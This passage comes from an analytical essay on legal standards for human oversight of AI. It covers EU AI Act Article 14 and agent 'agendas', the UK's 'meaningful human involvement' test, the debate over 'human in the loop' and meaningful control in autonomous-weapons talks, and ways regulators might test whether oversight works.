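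They match their design requirements to the clauses of Article 14(4). Records that the principal can compare with the agenda would help her understand and monitor the agent, as (a) requires. An agent that can take in her reasons, and not only rules, would help her interpret its output, as (c) requires. Being able to revise the agenda, along with triggers that pause the agent and call her in, would let her override or stop it, as (d) and (e) require. They list no match for (b), on automation bias, although a principal who has seen months of good results may inspect the next batch carelessly.

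The argument is convincing as a claim that advance limits can be part of effective oversight, but it would be much weaker as a claim that they are enough. Article 14(4)(d) concerns the ability to reject an output "in any particular situation", and an agenda the group leader writes on Monday does not enable her to do that on Wednesday unless something alerts her. Baum and colleagues accept this, describing advance limits as a complement to live intervention and claiming only that their framework is "prima facie compatible" with the article.

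It is also unclear who would owe the duty. Baum and colleagues think that writing the agenda could fall to the deployer under Article 26, while the provider would have to build an agent that can follow one. But under Article 25, a deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and they consider it an open question whether writing an agenda could count as such a modification. If it could, a company that wrote careful instructions might take on a provider's much heavier duties, which it could avoid by writing almost nothing. The Commission could remove this incentive by stating in guidance that setting limits within the provider's intended purpose is not a substantial modification.

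### "Meaningful" as a legal term

Some laws use the word "meaningful". The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision about a person as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and gives people safeguards against significant decisions of this kind. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act does not specify how much involvement is enough, but lets ministers add detail. A lender whose staff approve each refusal in a few seconds could claim that their involvement was meaningful, and the Act's text alone would not be enough to refute the claim.

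Critics have long made this objection to meaningful human control. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) makes a similar objection to the main alternative, "human in the loop". DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues that the term has no qualitative threshold and that its meaning depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is "in the loop" if the loop includes steering, but only "on the loop" if it includes just speed and distance. He wants the US Department of Defense to replace the loop with meaningful human control as its standard for AI in targeting.

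The new phrase is better because it at least addresses the quality of a person's involvement. But it does not set the missing threshold, so DiNapoli offers his own baseline test. He also thinks US practice already amounts to such a standard, in a disjointed form. If so, adopting the phrase without a test might change very little.

Diplomats negotiating on autonomous weapons have changed their wording without settling what it requires. The expert group working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in its draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025). Its chair had asked whether this would allow people to exercise control before a weapon selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The draft comes closest to tracing in a passage on measures that help users understand how a weapon functions,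 which campaigners welcomed in Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026). Türkiye's view, recorded in a United Nations transcript, is that references to control and judgment create no new legal standard. In November 2026 the convention's review conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument but left open whether it will be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued that week, the International Committee of the Red Cross kept the older phrase in the title and regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty.

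Defenders of a flexible standard can reply that law often relies on such standards. "Reasonable care" has no exact measure, and judges have applied it to machines that nobody imagined when courts first used the term. A precise rule can also be worse, because people can comply with it without serving its purpose. A requirement that an officer approve every target is easy to check, but an officer can meet it in 20 seconds without examining anything.

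The reply is good, but it depends on who applies the standard. British courts have decided many cases about careful driving, so a company interpreting "careful and competent" in the 2024 Act can compare its car's driving with those cases. Data protection regulators and courts could build a similar body of decisions about meaningful involvement. Weapons are the hardest case because few attacks come before a court, the evidence is often secret, and states that disagree about a term may each keep applying their own interpretation.

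Regulators could use tracking and tracing even where the law doesn't mention them. To judge whether oversight of a hiring tool is effective, an inspector could plant wrong recommendations among the right ones and count how many of the wrong ones recruiters reject. She could also ask the recruiters to predict how the tool would treat an unusual applicant. She would still have to decide what score is good enough, which should probably depend on how much harm it does to wrongly reject an applicant and how easily the applicant can have the decision reversed.
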